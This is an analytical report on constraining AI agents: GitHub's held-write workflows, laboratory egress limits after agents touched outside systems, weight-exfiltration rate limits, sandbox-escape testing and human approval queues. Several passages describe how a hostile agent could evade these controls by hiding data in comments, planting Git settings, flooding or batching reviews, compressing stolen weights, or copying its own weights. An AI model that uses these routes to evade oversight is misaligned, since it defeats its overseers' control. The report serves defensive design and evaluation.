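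The agent can continue working while its messages are in the outbox, so Cordon is closer to the asynchronous channel than LogAct is. But the agent can't get a reply to a message that Cordon hasn't sent. If the water plant's agent needed a supplier's quote before choosing a filter, it would have to finish one task to ask for the quote and start another to place the order.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent caused harm every time. Versions of existing defences stopped the harm in 14 workflows, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so this result doesn't show how well it would find other kinds. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents completed about as many with Cordon as without it.

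The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without protection. When a reviewer approved every flagged action, it took 31.4 seconds, including roughly 12 seconds of waiting for approval. A careful person might need several minutes to respond. When the reviewer rejected every flagged action, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early.

Cordon covers only operations that go through it and whose effects it can observe. It wouldn't protect against a plugin that secretly contacts another service, and it can't recall a message it has sent. Holding messages back helps only if the final check catches the harmful ones. GitHub uses a similar delay for agents that work on software projects, holding each agent's write requests until that agent has stopped.

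## GitHub Agentic Workflows: write requests held until the agent stops

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. People report problems by opening an issue and propose code changes by opening a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an AI agent do some of this work unattended, such as reading new issues every night and proposing fixes.

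GitHub Agentic Workflows resembles the water plant's request channel more closely than any other system already in use. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. It writes requests in a fixed format, and the system doesn't act on any of them until the agent has stopped running.

The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs on temporary virtual machines. Programs in such a job normally share files, passwords and network access. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a blog post from March 2026, explains that this sharing is convenient for ordinary scripts, which behave predictably. A hijacked agent with the same access could read the passwords and send them anywhere.

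### One run, step by step

Suppose the water company keeps its control scripts on GitHub, and an engineer has opened an issue about the faulty one.

1. Before any run, an employee writes the agent's instructions in a text file, with settings that list the requests it may make. A compiler turns the file into a fixed sequence of jobs.
2. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment on the virtual machine, with read-only access to the repository. A firewall limits which websites it can reach. The passwords for GitHub and for the AI model stay in other containers.
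3. The agent reads the issue, edits its own copy of the script and tests it. To propose the change, it calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds it as one line to a file.
4. The agent stops. A detection job then gives the requests and the changed code to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This agent has no write access and can return only a pass or a fail. If it returns a fail, the workflow ends without changing anything.
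5. Another job, which has write access, checks the requests again, cleans their text and carries them out.

The last job gets only the permissions that the listed requests need. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) recommends a separate job for each type of request, so that the job that opens issues can't change code. But GitHub's user documentation, *Safe Outputs*, describes one consolidated job, which would hold all the enabled permissions unless the workflow's author sets up separate credentials.

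The detection job is a weaker check than the separation of permissions. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions. If training gave that model an unwanted aim, both agents may share it. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners for passwords or known coding flaws. They can also set the detection job to warn instead of block, in which case flagged comments appear with a caution notice but flagged merges are still blocked.

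The channel isn't strictly one-way, because the tool reports to the agent whether it recorded a request and, if not, which rule the request broke. The agent can therefore learn the format rules by trial and error. It can't find out during the run what the detection job would reject, but an agent in a later run can, by reading the repository to see which earlier requests took effect.

Holding the requests also closes a timing channel. All the writes happen after the agent stops, so an accomplice watching the repository can't tell when the agent made each request. The accomplice can still see roughly how long the run took.

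### What a request contains

A request to open an issue about the control script might look like this:

| Field | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | create_issue | Must be a type the author has enabled |
| Title | Relief valve script ignores failed sensor | Required, at most 256 characters |
| Body | A description of the fault | Required, 20 to 65,000 characters |
| Labels | bug | Optional, must already exist in the repository |
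| Fields | Priority: High | Optional, must match fields the repository uses |
| Parent | 41 | Optional, the number of a larger issue that this one belongs to |
| Temporary ID | aw_valve1 | Optional, "aw_" and then 3 to 8 letters or digits |

The tool rejects any field that the format doesn't define. The system also sets some fields that the agent appears to control. When an engineer's issue triggers a workflow that may post one comment, by default the comment goes to that issue and the system ignores any other issue number the agent supplies, so the agent can't redirect the comment by mislabeling it.

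Most of the fields are narrow, but the body is not. If it contains only the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, it can carry

65,000 × log₂ 95 ≈ 427,000 bits, or about 53 kilobytes.

Sending that much through the water plant's job codes would take 142 days. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 39 characters. By default, an issue can also have ten text attachments of up to a megabyte each.

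GitHub limits the number of requests as well as their format. The default is one new issue per run, and workflow authors can raise it. If the limit is three and the agent asks for four, the specification requires the system to reject all four, because carrying out only some of them might leave the project in an inconsistent state. Someone who plants an instruction to file one issue too many could therefore suppress a genuine warning in the same batch. The limits also apply to each run separately, so a workflow with a limit of one issue can still open 100 issues a day if it runs 100 times.

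The system then cleans the text. It removes invisible characters and hidden comments, which a person reading the page wouldn't see but another AI agent might. It removes links to websites that aren't on an approved list, and disables mentions of users who aren't on another list so the agent can't notify them. It also puts a backslash in front of a command such as "/close" at the start of a comment, because other automated programs on GitHub run such commands.

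This is the "input sanitization" that Bratus advised against. GitHub's specification partly addresses his objection by requiring that cleaning a text twice give the same result as cleaning it once. A filter that turned "opopenen" into "open" would fail this test, because a second pass would delete the "open". But the specification exempts text formatted as code, and cleaning a plausible bug report cannot establish whether it is true. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce legitimate-looking but inappropriate content within its limits.

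### The threat model and what remains trusted

In March 2026 GitHub wrote that it assumes an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". It also assumes that the agent will communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has been given. GitHub describes prompt injection as the main danger, but the permissions restrict an agent with harmful aims of its own in the same way. FIDES, by contrast, trusts the model that chooses the actions.

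GitHub draws four principles from this: use several layers of defence, give the agent no secrets, hold and check every write, and log everything. The firewall logs which sites the agent contacts, and other components log its tool calls and its traffic with the AI model. Everything a built-in request creates carries a hidden marker naming the workflow, so an overseer who finds a strange comment can search for everything else the same workflow has written.

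The trusted computing base is large. GitHub lists the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the container software, the firewall, the program that passes messages to the AI model, the gateway that starts the agent's tools, the compiler and the settings. The components that hold and carry out the requests also belong on the list. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with about 10,000 in seL4.

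The specification describes a threat in which trusted components can become confused deputies. The agent can write files in its working folder, and a component that holds a GitHub password later runs Git, the program that tracks changes to code, in the same folder. Git reads its settings from that folder, and some settings name other programs for it to run. A hostile agent could plant settings that make the trusted component run the agent's program or treat the folder as a different repository. GitHub's defences include checking a compiler-generated list of folders and using a Git command that only reads a setting. According to the specification, an agent may still be able to redirect a permitted change to a folder of its choosing.

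Covert channels are outside the architecture's scope, although the March post assumes that agents will look for unintended ways to communicate. An agent that has read confidential code could hide some of it in the wording of an ordinary comment. By default, the system restricts the flow of data from private repositories to public places. This protects the water company from outsiders, but an accomplice on its staff could still receive the hidden code.

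### When the next step depends on the last one

Because writes are held until the agent stops, the agent can't see their results. GitHub reduces this problem in two ways. The agent can give a new issue a temporary ID, such as aw_valve1, and mention that ID in a comment. When the system opens the issue, it replaces the ID with the real number. The agent can also make one request depend on another, so that the comment appears only if the issue was opened. Like promise pipelining in the language E, these features work when the agent can decide on the whole chain in advance. They don't undo earlier steps if a later one fails.

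If the agent has to read the result of a write before deciding what to do next, it needs another run. In *chain agentic workflows together*, the software consultancy SSW advises putting any step that depends on an earlier step's output in a separate workflow. For example, one workflow could open issues about outdated documentation, and a second could read those issues and fix the documentation. An agent can itself request that the second workflow start if the workflow author has put that workflow on an approved list.

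Suppose the water company's agent proposes a new control script and needs to try it on the company's test rig, which only accepts scripts from pull requests. The first workflow ends by opening the pull request. A second has to read the test results and propose a correction, and a third has to check the corrected version. If each workflow takes ten minutes and each test takes five, the third workflow ends after 40 minutes. An agent with direct access would skip two of the three start-ups and detection jobs, and would still remember why it wrote the script that way.

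The project may also change while the agent is working. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system tries to apply the agent's changes to the latest version of the code. If they conflict with someone else's, it opens the pull request against the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

These delays are tolerable for most software work, because the agent can run many tests on its own copy before it stops, and a fix proposed overnight can usually wait until morning. The delays would be much harder to accept for an agent that had to respond to an emergency such as a burst pipe.

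### Requests that take effect without review

After the agent stops, its comments and new issues normally appear as soon as the automatic checks are complete, without a person reading them first. Even a label can have large effects because some projects use labels to start other workflows, so GitHub lets workflow authors block labels by pattern.

Workflow authors can also let an agent request a merge, a feature GitHub calls experimental. The request works only if the pull request has passed its required tests and reviews, and it cannot merge code into a protected branch or the project's default branch, which holds the main version of the code. The receiving branch must also have an open pull request of its own, so the change has to go through another merge before it reaches the main version.

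Another setting lets an author have new pull requests merge automatically once they meet the repository's rules. GitHub withholds the automatic merge if the detection job raises a warning, but otherwise the rules determine whether a person has to approve. GitHub cautions that a successful review request doesn't prove that the rules require human review. Agents can also submit reviews, and these can include approvals unless the author rules that out. GitHub recommends allowing agents only to comment.

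An overseer can require a person's approval before the job with write access starts. GitHub can also impose a waiting period at that point. A preview mode shows what the agent would have done without doing it. Each workflow's author chooses whether to use these features, so an auditor has to read the settings to know whether anyone reviews a given type of request.

### A code change is a wide message in a narrow envelope

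The pull request is probably the typed message that people most often receive from AI systems. Its outer fields are narrow, and the workflow author can set most of them in advance. For example, new pull requests are drafts by default, and the agent can't override this. The agent also can't choose which branch to change unless the author allows it.

The request contains a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. By default, the patch can cover up to 100 files and take up to 1,024 kilobytes. At 40 characters a line, that is about 26,000 lines, enough for almost any program. The checks on the request's outer fields don't determine what that program will do, and no checker can determine this for every program.

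By default, GitHub refuses patches that touch protected files, including lists of the outside software a project uses, instructions for AI agents and the settings for automated jobs. This stops an agent from rewriting its own instructions or quietly adding a malicious package. But the protection doesn't cover the control script, which is an ordinary file that the agent must be able to edit to make repairs.

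The limits on an agent also don't apply to its changes once they are merged. The control script has access to the relief valve, which the agent didn't, and after the merge the agent's code runs with the script's access. Sometimes the code runs before the merge, because many projects automatically test each pull request by running it, but pull requests from these agents don't start such tests by default.

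The water company could narrow the message by permitting changes to only one file and cutting the size limit to 10 kilobytes, or about 250 lines. That would make the patch easier to read, but even a small patch can do great harm. If the script opens the relief valve at 800 kilopascals, adding a zero would keep it shut until the pressure reached 8,000.

Unlike the fitter who receives a maintenance request, a reviewer can see exactly what would change, even if the agent's description is false, because the system builds the patch from the agent's actual edits. But the reviewer has to read the patch and work out its consequences rather than rely on the description.

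### Whether review keeps up

AI can write code much faster than people can read it. In its specification, GitHub calls manual approval an inadequate traditional remedy because approval gates create bottlenecks. A hijacked agent could make the bottleneck worse on purpose. In its March post, GitHub described a rogue agent that overwhelms maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests.

The default limit of one new pull request per run slows such a flood, but like the limit on issues, it applies to each run separately. Workflow authors can also have pull requests close automatically after a set number of days, which keeps the queue short but may discard a good repair that nobody had time to read.

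A firm that judges whether its reviewers are coping by the share of merged changes it later reverts, or undoes, could miss a rise in the number of mistakes. If it doubled its output from 1,000 pull requests to 2,000 in the same period and still reverted 2% of them, the number of reverts would rise from 20 to 40.

Reversals are also a poor measure of the harm that matters most to an overseer. A firm reverts a change only after someone finds a fault in it. A hidden security flaw might stay in the code for years without causing a reversal, and hurried reviewers might miss more such flaws.

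A better test would plant harmful changes among the honest ones and count how many the reviewers caught at different workloads.

Without good results from such a test, an overseer shouldn't treat a reviewer's approval of a large patch as equivalent to a gate's approval of a job code. Review also covers only what the agent submits. While running, the agent can exchange data with any website the firewall allows, and those exchanges aren't held for review.

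## Limits on outbound traffic in AI laboratories and test environments

AI developers and government testers often give agents more freedom than GitHub does, to find out what the agents can do. In 2026, agents under test at several organisations acted on outside systems that the agents' operators hadn't meant them to touch. The organisations then restricted the agents' network access, but rarely to anything as narrow as a list of job codes.

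A limit on outbound traffic can restrict where an agent connects or how much data leaves a network in a day. Testers mostly restrict connections, to keep agents away from other people's computers. Limits on volume mainly protect against the theft of model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

### Changes at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to run its cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests.

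On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that, with support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. It called this the first phase of the work and said it could now resume most of its evaluation activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

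Real-time monitoring can cover every run, whereas a later review of a sample may miss the runs with unsanctioned actions. AISI found such actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge. A reviewer who read 12 of the 122 runs at random would have had about a 34% chance of missing all ten.

But a monitor, typically another AI model, has to understand the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A program that counts the bytes leaving a network doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, and AISI's first warning in July came from data transfers.

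### Offline tests at Anthropic and stored web pages at OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted its tests in stages. Under the rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), its cyber evaluations run in a sandbox without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which the test software sends text to the model and receives its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules.

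Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. With only one layer, one wrong setting can leave an agent online in a test meant to be offline. Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it must stop and report the escape.

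That exercise provides better evidence when the model is honest, because a hostile model might find a gap and not report it. An overseer who distrusts the model should also have other models and human testers attack the sandbox.

Anthropic also built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Like LogAct's voters, it has to evaluate arbitrary commands. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

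In October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It did so even though its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the latest cases as having minimal real-world impact.

OpenAI made a similar change to training, where its most advanced models now use a stored version of the web instead of the live internet, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. An agent can read a saved page but can't fill in a form on the real site or leave a message there. A saved page may still contain a planted instruction, but an agent that obeys it has fewer ways to do harm.

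Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's agents tested the new restrictions on internet access and found weaknesses. OpenAI also concedes that it can't yet disconnect its infrastructure from the internet entirely, according to Ginzburg (2026) in the Hebrew-language article *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*.

Several security consultants want tests to run on machines with no network connection. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes one who says this "kind of isn't optional anymore". The people quoted work for firms that sell security products and services, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but they are right that a determined agent may find flaws in software restrictions. Complete disconnection would be awkward for outside testers, who under Anthropic's rules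 reach the model through its API. The developer would have to run the test itself or give the testers a copy of the weights, which could then be stolen from them too.

### The Australian guidance of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests of models with reduced safeguards. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, and to contain the agent in a controlled environment with monitoring, human oversight and a plan for incidents.

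The guidance recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Suppose the water company tests its agent with a password that expires after an hour. If the agent sends the password to an accomplice, the accomplice can use it for at most an hour, whereas a permanent password would work until somebody noticed and revoked it. An hour may still be long enough to do serious damage.

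Testers should also rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate the systems or stop a test. An agent that runs one command every two seconds can run 1,800 in an hour, so it could do a lot before even a response as fast as AISI's, and more if the operator has to look up which machine to disconnect.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic wants every prompt to state what the agent may and may not do, but as one layer among several. It also prefers instructions such as "You should not access the internet" to claims such as "You do not have internet access". If a wrong setting allows access anyway, a model that believes the claim may mistake real computers for simulated ones.

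### How the measures compare with a narrow interface

| Measure | Typed | Append-only | Asynchronous | One-way | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter internet access (AISI) | No | No | No | No | Where the agent can connect |
| Offline sandbox with a link to the model (Anthropic) | No | No | No | No | Everything except the exchange with the model |
| Stored web pages (OpenAI) | No | No | No | Yes, inwards | The agent's effect on live websites |
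| Real-time monitoring (AISI, Anthropic) | No | Only if the agent can't alter the records | No | No | Which actions go ahead |
| Short-lived credentials (Australian Signals Directorate) | No | No | No | No | How long copied access stays useful |
| Tested shutdown (Australian Signals Directorate) | No | No | No | No | How long a bad run continues |

Most of the answers are "no" because an agent in a cyber test has to run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. The link to the model carries free text in both directions, and the agent waits for each result. These measures mainly bring the tests closer to complete mediation by closing or monitoring routes to the outside.

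Testers could still send the result of a test through a narrow interface. AISI's challenge asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data (a flag) from a simulated network. A simple program can compare the agent's answer with the real flag and report only one bit, whether they match. The testers would also want the transcript, since it shows how the agent found the flag. They could copy it to an append-only log outside the sandbox, but anyone who read it would be reading free text from an untrusted AI.

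### Limiting how fast model weights can leave

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. It also introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. Security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual.

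The method works because the weights are so large. Suppose they take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes:

- At 1 gigabyte a day, copying them out takes 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.
- At 100 gigabytes a day, it takes 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 days.

An unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could carry them out in about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

The limit gives the overseer time to notice the theft. If detection takes a week, a thief limited to 100 gigabytes a day gets 70% of the weights, while one limited to 1 gigabyte a day gets 0.7%, which is not a working model. Anthropic expected its limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The announcement doesn't give the actual rate, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for Claude.

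Anthropic designed the controls mainly against sophisticated criminals and other attackers without government backing. The same rate limit would also slow an AI that tried to copy its own weights, because the limit applies no matter who sends the data. In August 2026 Anthropic listed its own models "hacking out" of its systems among its current risks. By then it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Blocking by default is stricter than a rate limit, but every exception has to be checked.

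A rate limit caps only channel capacity and has none of the four properties of a narrow interface. Like the cap on the water plant's job codes, it therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one gigabyte a day, or about 11,600 bytes a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than 3 milliseconds to send, and a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method takes about nine seconds.

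Sending the same terabyte at the job codes' rate of 375 bytes a day would take about 7 million years. No laboratory could run a popular AI service through a channel that narrow.

#### Compression and user traffic

A thief can reduce the amount of data to copy by rounding the weights. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief rounds it to 4, a one-terabyte model shrinks to 250 gigabytes, which takes 250 days to copy at 1 gigabyte a day, or two and a half days at 100. The rounded model would probably perform somewhat worse but could still be valuable. An overseer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy, which shrinks as compression improves.

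The service also has to send data to ordinary users. If 10 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of answers a day, it sends out 100 gigabytes a day. A total daily limit below that would cut off customers, but a limit of 100 gigabytes would let a thief who could use all of it take the uncompressed weights in ten days. A more careful thief might control some user accounts and disguise pieces of the weights as answers to them. At only 1% of the traffic, these pieces would total 1 gigabyte a day and be much harder to notice.

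The developer could set a separate limit for each account and compare the bytes sent with the length of the model's answers. It could also separate training machines from those that serve users, and let almost no data leave the training machines. But separate limits can add up, as GitHub's per-run limits do. If 100 machines may each send 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who controls all of them would again need ten days for the theft.

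Some legitimate transfers look like theft. When a developer moves a model to a new data centre, it may have to send the whole terabyte at once. The developer can allow an exception if two people approve it, but a thief who obtains both approvals can use the same exception. A network limit also does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk and walking out with it.

Anthropic found that setting the limits required it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that doing so also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

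### Less realistic tests and more work

AISI originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. An attacker can look up a software flaw published that morning, while an offline agent can use only what it learned in training and what the testers supply. An offline test may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. Stored web pages restore some realism, but they go out of date and can't reproduce a website that responds to what the agent does.

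Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet. When outside testers want internet access for an unreleased model, the company works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that exceed their declared scope. This keeps some realistic tests possible, but their safety depends on this monitoring. Testers could measure how much realism matters by giving the same model the same tasks with live access, with stored pages and with no network, and comparing the scores, though the live runs would carry the risk that the restrictions are meant to remove.

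Taking a sandbox offline can also break a task. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when its target is offline or the task is impossible, which makes them more likely to go outside the test's scope. Testers therefore have to confirm that each challenge can still be solved in the sandbox. If a challenge depends on an outside service, they have to build a working copy of that service or drop the challenge.

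These changes take time and staff. AISI assigned several teams to them and announced about two months after the incident that most testing could resume. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. At the end of August, some of that training was still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. The classifier for training also needed a different design from the one for tests, so that training wouldn't reward the model for learning to evade it.

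Anthropic's broader security drive, which began in April before the incidents, took more effort. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Blocking outbound traffic by default was only one part of the drive, so these figures overstate the effort required for traffic limits alone.

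## What the interfaces gain in auditing and lose in usefulness and time

None of the eight interfaces has every property of the water plant's request channel. GitHub's comes closest, while the traffic limits in AI laboratories have almost none of its properties. The losses in usefulness and time below were measured in very different ways, so they indicate where each interface's losses are large but don't allow a ranking.

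| Interface | Properties it has | What enforces them | What the check covers | When the check happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Asynchronous, one-way | Hardware with no return path | Direction only | Before the effect | No replies; 10% more traffic for error correction (calculated) |
| Cross-domain guard | Typed, one-way, usually asynchronous | Guard software, often with diodes | Format, labels and some meaning | Before | Two to five years and millions of dollars to build (estimate) |
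| Capability operating system | None by itself, but it can stop a program from bypassing a channel that has them | The kernel | Whether the program holds the right capability | Before | 13 person-years to write seL4 and prove it correct |
| Answer-only AI | Typed, if answers come from a list | A list of answers or a proof checker | Whether the answer is on the list or the proof is valid | Before anyone acts on the answer | 1 to 3 milliseconds per proof; nobody has measured the lost usefulness |
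| Typed messages between models | Typed | Software that restricts the reading model's output | Format only | Before | Bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0% |
| LogAct | Typed entries, append-only | Permissions on the log | Each proposed action | Before | Tasks took 82% longer |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Typed, asynchronous, nearly one-way | Separate jobs with separate permissions | Format, number and content of requests | Before, once the agent has stopped | A new run for each step that depends on an earlier write |
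| Laboratory traffic limits | None, except that stored web pages are one-way | Firewalls and network settings | Destination or volume | Before for blocked traffic, during or after for monitored actions | About two months before AISI could resume most testing |

An append-only log is the least common of these properties. Guards and GitHub's workflows also keep logs, but an overseer would have to check separately that nobody can rewrite them. GitHub requires requests to pass through storage that it describes as tamper-evident, which is a weaker guarantee than append-only.

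### Direction and access versus content

A data diode's one-way guarantee and seL4's integrity proof hold however capable the confined AI is. A more capable AI is more likely to find a forgotten cable or a misplaced seL4 capability, but the guarantee holds again once someone fixes the mistake. Simple format checks are also independent of the sender's ability, so a gate that accepts only eight job codes will reject a ninth from any sender.

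Checking content is different because the checker has to understand what a message will do and whether anyone wanted that. The AI may understand both better than the checker does.

Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

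Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. This is sensible, but it doesn't help the classifier recognize a harmful program that looks harmless.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by a programming agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might disagree more or less than the simulated reviewers did, but a company that asks its staff to stop "risky" requests should probably expect decisions to vary between shifts.

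### The review queue

When software can't judge a request, the gate has to hold it for a person. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average of *λ* an hour, and one reviewer takes them in order. The reviewer handles an average of *μ* = 12 an hour, or one every five minutes, though some take longer than others. If the review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from a request's arrival to its clearance is

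*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

- At 9 arrivals an hour, *W* = 1/(12 − 9) = 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes.
- At 11 arrivals an hour, *W* = 1/(12 − 11) = 1 hour.
- At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit.

Raising arrivals from 9 to 11 requests an hour triples the delay because the reviewer, now occupied 92% of the time instead of 75%, has little time to catch up after a busy spell. At exactly 12 an hour, the reviewer falls behind because time spent idle in a quiet spell can't be recovered. The water plant's maximum of 1,000 requests a day is about 42 an hour, which would need at least four such reviewers on duty day and night.

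Now suppose 18 requests arrive every hour, but one reviewer can handle only 12. The company could hire a second reviewer, batch the requests, check only a sample, or approve some types automatically.

With batching, the reviewer opens the queue once an hour and reviews all the waiting requests together. If seeing related requests side by side cuts the time for each to one minute, a batch of 18 takes 18 minutes. A request waits 30 minutes on average for the review to start and another 18 for the gate to release the batch, so the average delay is 48 minutes. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog essay by miclchen that proposes queues for agents' emails and calendar entries, estimates only two to five minutes for 20 routine actions, or 6 to 15 seconds each. But most of that saving comes from skimming, and the essay acknowledges that a hostile agent could submit many harmless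 actions to build up a good record and then slip a harmful action into a large batch.

With sampling, the reviewer checks a random third of the requests and the rest go straight through. Six requests an hour now reach the reviewer, and each is cleared in an average of 1/(12 − 6) hours, or ten minutes. An agent that makes a single bad request has a two-in-three chance of avoiding review. If it makes five, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an agent keeps ordering unnecessary filters, but it would probably miss a single request to open the relief valve.

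Automatic approval can cut the queue by the same amount. If two-thirds of the requests are for filters and inspections, approving those automatically leaves six an hour for the reviewer, and each is again cleared in ten minutes on average. The reviewer still checks every valve request. But no one checks whether the filter and inspection requests make sense, and a hijacked agent can concentrate on those.

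Some programming agents already take certain actions without review. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks for approval only when an action would cross its sandbox boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code's auto mode doesn't run the classifier on file reads or on edits to the current project, because users can reverse those edits with version control.

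The gate has to identify low-risk requests without relying on the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) warns that an agent's own account of where a request came from isn't a reliable reason to skip approval. Even a trustworthy gate can sort requests badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a rule against each category, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The water plant avoids most of this problem because its engineers can sort eight job codes by hand.

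### How carefully people approve requests

The queue formula treats every review as equally good, from a reviewer's first of the day to the fiftieth, but recent figures make that hard to believe.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, compared with an earlier figure of 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when the question is worth their time.

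An experiment in the same announcement is much stronger evidence. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

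Anthropic was arguing for auto mode when it published these numbers, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The difference is still too large to dismiss. But the classifier's 89% is not a good guide to how it would do against a hostile AI, because Anthropic tuned it to catch mistakes and excessive initiative. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

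People's own accounts of how they review requests are more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many seem to save their attention for the requests that matter, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

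Yan's study of 113 people without software backgrounds suggests that clearer wording and fewer requests aren't enough. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, all described on screen in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

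Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan can't say exactly why, but perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Fewer requests don't guarantee that people will think harder about those that remain.

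Reviewers can't judge some requests, however carefully they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't included enough information. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

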